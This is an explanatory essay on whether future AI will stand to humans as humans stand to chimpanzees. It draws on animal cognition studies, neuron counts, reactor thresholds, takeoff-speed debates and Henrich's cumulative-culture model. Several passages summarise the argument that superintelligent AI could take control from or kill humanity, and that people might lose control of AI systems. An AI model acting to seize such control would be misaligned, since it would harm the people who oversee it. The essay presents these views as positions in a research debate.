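# Will advanced AI be separated from humans by a qualitative divide, as humans are from other animals?

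## What a qualitative divide between humans and AI would mean

Since the field's first years, AI researchers have wondered what would happen if AI came to exceed human intelligence. A common analogy is that advanced AI would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. On this view, it would be far more capable than people and would control the future, and people would be unable to understand much of what it did, just as a chimpanzee could not learn physics however long it was taught.

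A qualitative divide between two kinds of mind is a difference in ability that more time, effort or numbers on the weaker side would not close. Most differences in ability can be closed in one of these ways. A slow typist can produce the same page as a fast one by taking longer, and ten weak rowers may keep up with two strong ones. Nobody has yet built the advanced AI in question, so the evidence on whether a qualitative divide will separate it from people is mostly indirect and relies heavily on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

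### Chimpanzees, leopards and a sample of one

In 2023 a short forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, questioned whether human dominance over chimpanzees shows that greater intelligence produces dominance. Humans are smarter than chimpanzees and dominate them completely, but if intelligence were the reason, other pairs of species should show the same pattern. Chimpanzees are smarter than the lions and leopards they live alongside, yet they do not reshape the forest to suit themselves, and the cats kill them fairly often. The writer, who disclaims any expertise, knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a region dominates it. The post concluded that humans dominate because a "qualitative difference" separates them from all other animals, not because they are smarter, and that those above this divide beat those below it.

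Field data support the premise about leopards, with some qualifications. In *The Effects of Leopard Predation on Grouping Patterns in Forest Chimpanzees*, Boesch (1991) estimated from five years of observation in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast that leopards caused 39% of 43 deaths in one community, more than any other cause, and that each chimpanzee could expect an attack about once every three years and four months. Observers had the chimpanzees in view for only 36% of daylight hours, so he extrapolated the first figure from four certain deaths and the second from 22 recorded encounters between leopards and chimpanzees. He also allowed that one leopard that favored chimpanzees as prey might account for most of the attacks. At Gombe in Tanzania, where leopards were almost absent, observers had recorded no predation in thirty years.

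Boesch's team also saw the chimpanzees chase leopards away nine times. Once, a group cornered a leopard in a hole under a fallen tree and jabbed at it with branches. After they lost interest, the leopard walked off, apparently unhurt. Corredor-Ospina, Kreyer and colleagues (2021) note in *First report of a leopard (Panthera pardus)–bonobo (Pan paniscus) encounter* that chimpanzees elsewhere have even taken prey from leopards. So neither species dominates the other, and the balance between them shifts with the local number of leopards. This is enough for the argument, which only requires that the cleverer species not be in charge.

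It is less certain that this reflects a qualitative divide. Leopards have claws, a killing bite and the advantage of ambush, and a chimpanzee's extra intelligence may be too little to outweigh them. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggested that intelligence becomes useful once an animal can make better weapons than the ones other animals grow. If so, the minds on either side of that threshold might differ only by degree. The leopard example fits both this explanation and a qualitative divide.

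In any case, the post concludes only that a similar divide might lie between humans and future AI systems. The writer could think of various things that might create one, but whether it would exist seemed "a genuinely open question", and the writer had seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that it would.

### Understanding, ability and power

"Divide" covers at least three different things here. The human–chimpanzee case hides this, since today all three occur in it together.

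A gap in understanding exists where one side can grasp things that the other could never grasp, however long it tried. Such a gap need not make the first side more powerful. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay against the ape analogy, argues that early humans presumably had roughly the same potential as people now to learn science and mathematics, and lacked only a culture that could teach them. No chimpanzee has that potential. Yet a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman as saying that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman may be overstating this. Another commenter objects that anatomically modern humans already relied on inherited techniques of cooking and grinding, and that people underrate hunter-gatherer technology. Still, foragers whose children could have learned calculus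 did not govern the apes living near them, and their potential to understand more had not yet greatly changed what they could do.

A jump in ability is a very large change in what a system can do that results from a small change in its brain, design or resources. Learning Arabic numerals can produce one, since someone who picks up the notation in a few weeks can then do long multiplications they could not manage before. The new skill gives them no power over their neighbours, and it opens no gap in understanding, because the neighbours could learn the notation next month. As another commenter observes, most people can learn mathematics with Arabic numerals, though few would have invented them.

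A gap in power means that the stronger side reliably gets its way against the weaker one. The clearest example is between groups of humans. Vinding places the great leap in technology between early humans and today's humans, not between chimpanzees and early humans. A modern army would defeat a Stone Age band every time, but if Vinding is right about potential, a child from that band raised in a modern city could learn whatever the soldiers know. The army's advantage came from thousands of years of accumulated tools and knowledge, not from a small change.

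Superior thinking does not guarantee power, even in a direct contest. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly made it impossible for himself to swerve beats a cleverer opponent, whose best reply is then to swerve. Many real conflicts look more like chicken, or like trade, than like chess. Advocates of the ape analogy tend to reason from chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the better thinker usually wins.

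AI could be divided from humans in one of the three senses but not the others, so what people should expect depends on which one they mean. A system might produce proofs that no human could ever follow and still control nothing. A very large workforce of AI systems might end up controlling a great deal even if none of them thinks more deeply than the people who employ them.

### Threshold effects

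Brains evolved in small steps, and AI models also improve in fairly small steps, so anyone who expects a jump in ability has to explain where it would come from. The usual explanation is a threshold effect, in which a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical value and the outcome changes greatly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, illustrate the idea with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

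When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. NAVSEA's *Reactor Dynamics Practice Problems for Technical Majors*, a US Navy training sheet, defines the multiplication factor, *k*, as the number of neutrons that fission produces in one generation divided by the number lost to absorption and leakage in the previous generation. A population of 100 neutrons therefore becomes 100 × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations.

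Suppose a reaction starts with 100 neutrons. If *k* is 0.99, each generation is one percent smaller than the last, and the reaction dies out after a total of 10,000 neutrons. If *k* is 1.01, each generation is one percent larger, so after 1,000 generations there are about 2.1 million neutrons, and nothing in the formula limits further growth. The physics of each collision is the same in both cases, but a difference of 0.02 in *k* determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing.

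The formula also shows that this threshold can be detected before it is reached, because the total rises steeply as *k* approaches the critical value. The total is 1,000 neutrons at *k* = 0.9, 10,000 at 0.99 and 100,000 at 0.999. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a US Department of Energy handbook, uses the same factor, 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), to calculate the steady neutron level of a reactor with a constant neutron source below the critical point.

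Enrico Fermi's group relied on this kind of warning when it built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, the builders stacked graphite and uranium in layers and measured the neutron activity at the centre as the pile grew. They plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size, then extended the line to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. That layer came at three quarters of the height that the most cautious theoretical estimates had called for.

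According to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016), on December 2 Fermi had the last neutron-absorbing rod pulled out another twelve inches, and the pile went critical, with a *k* of 1.0006. It did not explode, and the reaction grew slowly because a small share of the neutrons from fission emerges late. Smyth gives a doubling time of about four hours with a rod one centimetre beyond the critical position.

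So a threshold need not bring a sudden outcome, and people can foresee it if they know which quantity to track, as Fermi's group did. Nobody knows which quantity to track for intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares infer from the likeness between human and chimpanzee brains that at least one threshold exists, but they concede in If Anyone Builds It that no one understands what carried human ancestors across it, so no one can tell how close an AI system is to anything comparable. They take this as a reason to act early. It is also a reason to treat the prediction itself as tentative, because a claim about an unidentified quantity with an unknown critical value is hard to test. Where a threshold effect exists, it explains a jump in ability but does not settle whether those below the threshold could come to understand what lies above it.

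### AGI, superintelligence and Bostrom's three forms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, across virtually all such tasks. Writers define these terms differently. The definitions here follow *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

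To count as superintelligence under their definition, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because humans with unlimited access to new tools could first build a superintelligence and have it do the task, and then no machine would ever qualify. The system must also be broadly capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not count because each is superhuman in only one domain.

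Passing this test would not establish a qualitative divide. A machine could outperform 30,000 experts working for ten years, or 300,000 person-years of work, and still lose to three million experts working for a century. Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on one continuum. They borrow the idea from the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. That measure does not require a break anywhere on the scale.

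In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superior intellect could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and suits tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, but it need not be faster than humans at the tasks they can do. Only this last form resembles the divide between humans and other animals, which Bostrom uses to explain it.

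Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. This makes the line between quantity and quality less firm than it looks, since a speed superintelligence is a human-like mind with more time, and humanity can also have more time. But a civilization that builds a machine able to understand something does not thereby understand it, so indirect reach may be useless for understanding even if it is as good as direct ability for power.

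### AI in late 2026, and the positions on a divide

Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. The feats they list include proving a result about the equations of fluid flow, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

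There are three main positions on whether a divide lies ahead. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI will "probably" cross critical thresholds and take off. Vinding argues that the human leap cannot recur, because it was a move from having no science or accumulating technology to having some, which can happen only once. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says the question is open.

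Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Vinding less directly than it may seem, because they focus on different things. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a jump in ability, but say their case for catastrophe does not depend on one, because they think AI that surpassed people gradually would be just as deadly. Vinding is mainly concerned with understanding, and with whether future minds would be as opaque to humans as human science is to apes. Even if he is right that they would not be, people could still lose control to machines whose workings they understood quite well.

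## Humans and chimpanzees: what separates them and how it arose

Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago, and their brains still have the same main parts. The most obvious difference is that a human brain is roughly three times as large as a great ape's. If that enlargement alone turned an ape into an animal that can learn physics, the human case is a worrying precedent for AI, because developers can enlarge a model far more easily than they can invent a new kind of model. If something else made the difference, the precedent is weaker, or at least different.

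### Brain size and neuron counts

Two brains of the same weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a way to count them by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in small samples. Their method gives an average of about 86 billion neurons for a human brain. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares this with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

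About 16 billion of a human's neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language and planning depend. That share is ordinary, since the cortex holds between 12% and 25% of the neurons in most mammals, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. If the chimpanzee share is also 19%, a chimpanzee's cortex has about five billion neurons, a third of the human number. Herculano-Houzel's group concluded in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* that the human brain is not extraordinary for a primate. It has unusually many neurons, but its mass is what one would expect for that number, and its ratio of cortex to the rest of the brain is also as expected.

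Elephants have more neurons than humans, so human ability can't simply reflect the largest total number of neurons, a possibility raised in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has fewer than six billion. So if neuron numbers explain human ability, the neurons that matter are probably those in the cortex.

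The human figures are also less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) questioned whether anyone knows how many neurons the human brain has, while *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defended that estimate against complaints about small samples and the counting method. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion. In each study, the highest individual count was at least double the lowest. Some of that spread is probably measurement error. But if healthy people differ twofold in cortical neurons, and nearly all of them can learn to talk and count, then a threefold difference from chimpanzees looks rather small to explain the gap in abilities, unless a threshold lies somewhere between the two species.

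Small changes in how genes switch on and off could account for much of the increase in neurons in humans. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on brain tissue grown from human and chimpanzee cells. The cells that give rise to neurons spent 17.5 hours in one phase of their division cycle in the human tissue, compared with 12.8 hours in the chimpanzee tissue. More rounds of division early in development produce more of these parent cells, and so a larger cortex.

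### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Comparing abilities is harder than comparing brains, because most experiments test one species on one skill. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not been to school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, and included following a reward as it moved between hiding places and judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social. In one, the experimenter showed how to solve a simple but unobvious problem and then let the child or ape try it.

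The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding food by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
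| Reading gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence, since that should have put the children ahead in every area. They proposed instead that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to learn everything else from their culture. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

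Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks partly because of how the scores were averaged. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect but did much worse on the fourth, the stick task. That task was a single trial, yet it makes up a quarter of the causality score. Without it, children lead on causality by 80% to 63%. Averaging also affects the social score. Learning from a demonstration was tested in only three trials, but it counts for a third of that score and produces about two thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees. Children also lead in communication and in reading others, but by much less.

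Given the causality results, Herrmann and colleagues allowed that the distinctively human ability may instead be understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one kind.

The tests may also miss differences in capacity. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes. A macaque's brain has around 6.4 billion neurons, less than a quarter as many as a chimpanzee's. If a fourfold difference in neurons barely changes the scores, then equal scores for toddlers and chimpanzees are poor evidence that their brains have equal general capacity. The chimpanzees also averaged ten years old and had completed most of their development, whereas the children were two and had yet to learn nearly everything that makes an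 adult human different from an ape.

### The dispute over number memory

One experiment seemed to put chimpanzees ahead of humans in working memory. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned the numerals one to nine in order. Five numerals flashed on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 79% of trials right. None of the nine university students who tried the task came close. Matsuzawa told Live Science, in *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, that young chimpanzees had better working memory for numerals than human adults.

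However, Ayumu had practised over many sessions, while the students had not practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice and found that they matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, reported that two trained students did substantially better than he had. Each study had only two people, so the results are weak evidence about humans in general, but they are enough to show that Ayumu's performance doesn't establish a chimpanzee advantage.

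Estimates of how far chimpanzees' working memory falls short of ours vary. *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, a review by Read, Manrique and Walker, puts it at two items, give or take one, against about seven for humans. In *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, published in The Conversation, researchers gave a higher estimate after testing whether chimpanzees could search boxes for food without revisiting any. The best performers remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. The two estimates need not conflict, because remembering which boxes one has opened may be easier than holding a sequence in mind. But the difference between two and four matters a good deal for one theory of what makes humans unusual.

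### A new kind of reasoning

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, argued that Darwin was wrong to call the mental difference between humans and other animals one of degree. Many animals can learn relations they perceive directly, such as one object being larger than another. Penn and colleagues held that only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. In their view, the same capacity underlies analogies, logical inference, and explanations that appeal to things nobody can see, such as forces and beliefs.

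Some animal experiments appear to contradict this. In a relational matching task, an animal that sees two identical objects, AA, has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and baboons have all passed some version of the task. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by picking the pair that looks about as varied as the first.

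Entropy, a standard measure of variety, makes this reply testable. A display of *n* icons that are all different has an entropy of log₂ *n* bits, and a display of identical icons has zero. Sixteen different icons give 4 bits, which is easy to tell from zero, but two give only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore have trouble recognising "different" when there are only two icons, but no new trouble with "same". Fagot and colleagues had already run this experiment in 2001 with two baboons and two people, all of whom learned the task with 16 icons. With only two icons, the people were barely affected, while the baboons fell to chance on "different" trials and did as well as before on "same" trials.

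The fit is striking, but it comes from only two baboons, and it doesn't explain where the human concept comes from. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) accepted that other animals cannot reason about relations as humans do, but asked whether external systems of symbols, such as language, might be responsible for the difference. Chimpanzees who have learned tokens for "same" and "different" match relations better than chimpanzees who have not. Children under four also tend to fail at matching relations unless someone gives them a word for the relation. If learning a token can partly close the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the difference looks less like a missing faculty.

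Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributed the apparent discontinuity to the extinction of the species most closely related to humans. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, people might see gradual differences where they now see a gap. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, so their account also requires intermediate steps. However, the survival of intermediate species would not have made humans and chimpanzees any more alike, or brought chimpanzees any closer to learning physics.

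### More of the same capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think the search for one special faculty is a mistake. Researchers have variously proposed language, imitation, insight into other minds and reasoning about relations as the crucial faculty, but each proposal leaves the other human talents unexplained. Humans also do better than other animals at tasks that need none of these faculties. In an experiment that involved picking the odd one out of three objects, six-year-old children took 96 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while chimpanzees took 2,208 and monkeys took 3,508.

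Cantlon and Piantadosi instead propose a general increase in information capacity, which they define as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They argue that more capacity, besides making thinking faster or more reliable, lets a mind grasp whole classes of patterns that it otherwise could not.

A small increase in memory, from three items to five, might give a mind analogy and grammar at about the same time, which would be a threshold effect. A learner who can hold all four letters of the sequence ABAB can notice that AB repeats and predict what follows, but one who can hold only three sees ABA, which is too short to show that AB repeats. In a computer model that searched for the shortest rule to generate each sequence, rules shorter than the sequence generally appeared only once memory reached four or five items. Below that, the best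 strategy was to memorise the sequence. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts, and so does the simplest case of one phrase nested inside another that can be told apart from repetition.

A theorem in computer science shows that a difference in quantity can produce a difference in kind. A machine whose working memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only "regular" patterns, the kind that a device with a fixed number of internal states can check. It can verify that a string consists of AB repeated, but it needs more memory to verify that a string has some number of As followed by exactly as many Bs. However, the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit, whereas every real brain has a fixed size. It also doesn't show whether a difference in quantity produced a difference in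 kind in human ancestors.

The evidence from language training fits the theory fairly well. Researchers brought up a child and a bonobo with similar exposure to spoken words and a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing at around age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced. It could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, which takes some grasp of syntax. But it struggled when it had to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes, apparently because of the length of the list rather than the grammar.

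Cantlon and Piantadosi also suggest that what looks like a special social skill in the toddler experiment may depend on how much a learner can take in at once. Watching a demonstration is demanding because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. In a study with a three-stage puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages by watching, but only human children learned all three.

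Their theory has three weaknesses. They acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly, which invites circular reasoning, since researchers can blame a species' poor performance on low capacity when the poor performance is their only evidence of it. The developmental timetable is also unclear. They cite work that puts relations among four elements at about age eleven, then suggest that children manage four items between three and five. Finally, if some chimpanzees can hold four or more items, as the box-searching experiment indicates, they have reached the supposed threshold without the abilities that should follow. Defenders could say that remembering places differs from holding a sequence, but then the theory needs more than one kind of capacity.

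The two explanations have different implications for minds more advanced than ours. If human minds crossed from perceiving relations to reasoning about them, there may be no comparable step left to take. If they merely have more capacity, then humans have a limit too, and Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. Most people already lose track of a sentence with two clauses nested one inside the other. But with paper, a mathematician can follow a proof many thousands of times longer than anything she can hold in mind, so a limit on what people can hold in mind at once does not necessarily limit what they can come to understand.

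### Recent findings in bonobos and chimpanzees

Several experiments since 2025 have narrowed the list of things that only humans do. For *Extensive compositionality in bonobos* (2025), Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend recorded 700 calls and call combinations from wild bonobos and estimated what each call meant from what was happening when it was made. They found combinations in which one call modifies the meaning of another, roughly as "bad" does in "bad dancer". Linguists had generally thought that other apes couldn't do this.

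In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees a clue that one of two boxes held food, let them choose a box, then gave them a clue that favoured the other. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger and to keep their choice when it was weaker. They also responded when the experimenters undermined the original clue, which suggests they kept track of why they had chosen a box. This comes close to the reasoning about unseen things that Penn and colleagues (2008) attributed only to humans. Their claim of "compelling evidence of an absence" of such reasoning in other animals now looks too strong.

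Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. They pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one, and asked him where the juice was. He picked the right cup about two thirds of the time, compared with half by guessing. In a separate test, he usually preferred real juice to imaginary juice. Kanzi was one animal with a very unusual upbringing, so his success is better evidence of what a bonobo brain can learn to do than of what bonobos ordinarily do.

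All three results favour a difference of degree, because they show the partial success that Cantlon and Piantadosi predict. Researchers keep finding ingredients of human thought in other apes, but none of these results noticeably narrows the gap in understanding arithmetic, let alone physics.

### From a larger brain to larger AI models

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument for thresholds in AI on brain anatomy. In If Anyone Builds It, they observe that chimpanzees and humans both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main difference is that they are three or four times larger. Human ancestors acquired this larger brain in small steps, and an enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees then opened quickly by evolutionary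 standards. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if more of roughly the same machinery could produce such a gap in apes, it can probably do so in AI.

Neuron counts support the anatomical premise well, as does the apparent ease with which development can produce a larger cortex. The causal step, that the enlargement produced the new abilities, is weaker, because an accompanying change in wiring may have mattered more. The step holds if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right. But Penn and colleagues argue that humans acquired a new way of representing the world, in which case the equivalent in AI would be a new design, not a bigger model. Herrmann and colleagues' theory creates a different difficulty. If human children pulled ahead by absorbing what others know, AI models have had that advantage from the start, because they train on much of what humans have written. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this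 point, and say that language and science might not be thresholds for AI at all.

A threefold increase also means little unless we know where on the scale it falls. According to If Anyone Builds It, the language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, was 1.8 trillion. That is more than six triplings. Perhaps one of them took AI across the threshold that human ancestors crossed, or perhaps that threshold is still ahead. Anyone making the argument has to claim that AI has yet to cross this threshold or will meet another, and the human case cannot show whether that is true.

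Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees in a short time, but argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at science and technology partly because evolution never selected them for it. Evolution selected for surviving offspring, and making slightly better tools or passing on slightly more knowledge did little to help an ape have more of them. Once these skills began to help human ancestors reproduce, selection improved them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last, so he expects AI to improve more steadily, without a similar sudden jump.

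The AI researcher Rohin Shah illustrates the idea with a physics student who turns to abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. Anyone who measured only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap. But the student had spent years learning the necessary mathematics while pursuing physics, and would have made steadier progress in algebra by pursuing it from the start.

Christiano's reply depends on two conditions. First, animals like chimpanzees could have developed much better cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching, if selection had favoured those skills. Second, AI developers don't have blind spots as large and long-lasting as evolution's. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined both conditions in 2020 and gave them rough probabilities of 50% and 30% respectively.

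His doubt about chimpanzees is that culture may be almost useless to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) individuals before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 individuals at 90% accuracy and 20 at 95%. The same formula applies to neutrons in a reactor below the critical point, and it rises steeply as *p* approaches 1. If so, the abrupt change was not due to evolution failing to select for something useful. A small improvement in copying becomes far more useful at a certain stage, and developers who aimed at usefulness all along would run into the same steep rise. One objection is that skills differ in difficulty. Animals might master the easy ones first, so the number of skills they can pass on could grow smoothly even if each one arrives abruptly.

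Ngo also questions whether developers would find every simple, powerful change early. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969. He doubts that anyone studying chimpanzees before humans existed would have guessed how much chimpanzees stood to gain from learning from each other. An idea that works best with a lot of computing power could also produce a bigger jump if it is discovered late, because computers will have improved in the meantime.

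Developers want useful AI, but they train models on tasks they can score and hope that the resulting skills carry over to tasks they cannot. If an important ability contributes little to those scores, training may do little to develop it, much as evolution did little to develop scientific ability in apes. Shah replies that this understates the difference between AI development and evolution, because people, unlike evolution, can foresee that an ability would be valuable and set out to build it.

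If Ngo's two conditions were independent, his estimates would imply only a 15% chance that Christiano's reply holds in full. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden leap, because he was unsure he had divided the question correctly and knew he had left out most of the relevant considerations. He also pointed out that Christiano's "gradual" course is much faster than most people outside the field expect. The disagreement is over whether AI would pull away from humans in one abrupt jump or over several years of very rapid improvement, which might look the same to the species left behind.

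## Cumulative culture: when human knowledge began to build up

The toddlers who tied with chimpanzees on physical problems were far better at learning a solution from someone else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks this kind of learning matters more to human success than individual cleverness. He argues that humans pulled away from other animals because they crossed a threshold in passing knowledge on. The result was cumulative culture, in which each generation inherits knowledge and technique, improves them a little and hands them on. After enough generations, people depend on tools and recipes that none of them could have invented alone.

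A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises the argument in Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* that a large brain is not much use without a culture to learn from. Most people alive today would soon die if they had to live as foragers with nobody to teach them, and European explorers repeatedly got into this kind of trouble. The commenter also describes a feedback loop in which cooking and grinding food allowed human ancestors to evolve smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and bigger brains made them better at learning how to cook and grind. If brains and culture drove each other in this way, asking which one made the difference may be a bad question.

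### How imperfect copying creates a threshold

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, turned part of this theory into an equation. Suppose *N* people learn a craft such as making fishing nets, and all of them try to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most will not match her, because watching an expert reveals only some of what she knows. The most common result is below her skill by an amount α, and β measures how much results vary between learners. Occasionally, a lucky mistake or an experiment produces a net-maker better than the expert.

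Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. On this curve the average result is 0.577β above the most common one, and the best of *N* results is, on average, β ln *N* above the average. The expert therefore starts β ln *N* ahead of her own generation. The average learner who copies her ends up α − 0.577β behind her. The difference between these two amounts is the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

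change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill accumulates only if this is positive, which requires

*N* > e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, the exponent is 6.423 and the threshold is about 616 learners. A community of 600 loses 0.026β of skill per generation, and one of 650 gains 0.054β. Nobody would notice either change in a lifetime, but after 100 generations the smaller community has lost 2.6β and the larger one has gained 5.4β. Crossing the threshold turns loss into gain, but close to it the change is slow, as it was in Fermi's reactor just past its critical point.

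The threshold number of learners varies by craft. It is about 227 when α/β is 6 and about 1,674 when α/β is 8. Each one-unit increase in this measure of difficulty multiplies the required number of learners by 2.7, so a modest improvement in copying can have the same effect as a very large increase in population.

Copying accuracy is also the most important factor in other models. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (2012), Lewis and Laland compared it with several ways of producing new cultural traits. They found that accuracy mattered most and that progress depended more on combining existing traits than on inventing entirely new ones, which had almost no effect.

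In simulations from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), where most individuals already learned from others, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85%. Where most individuals learned by themselves, which is the more plausible starting point, the threshold was nearly 100%. The simulations may exaggerate this, since their design was biased against social learning. But a higher threshold makes sense, because copying neighbours is of little use when they know nothing worth copying. It might also explain why cumulative culture is so rare, if a species has to be good at social learning before it benefits from it.

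### Tasmania and the dispute over population size

Henrich built his model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

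At least some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the record. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although Henrich acknowledges a rival theory that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

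He estimated that 800 to 1,000 of the 4,000 Tasmanians could have taken part in learning a given craft. By his equation, a pool of that size can sustain crafts with an α/β of up to about 7.4, while 4,000 learners could sustain 8.9. Isolation should therefore have made the Tasmanians lose their hardest crafts but keep the easier ones, and their stone tools did improve slightly. Cold is a poor alternative explanation, because the foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar or harsher climate yet made arrows in a 14-step process that required seven tools. Those foragers also stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

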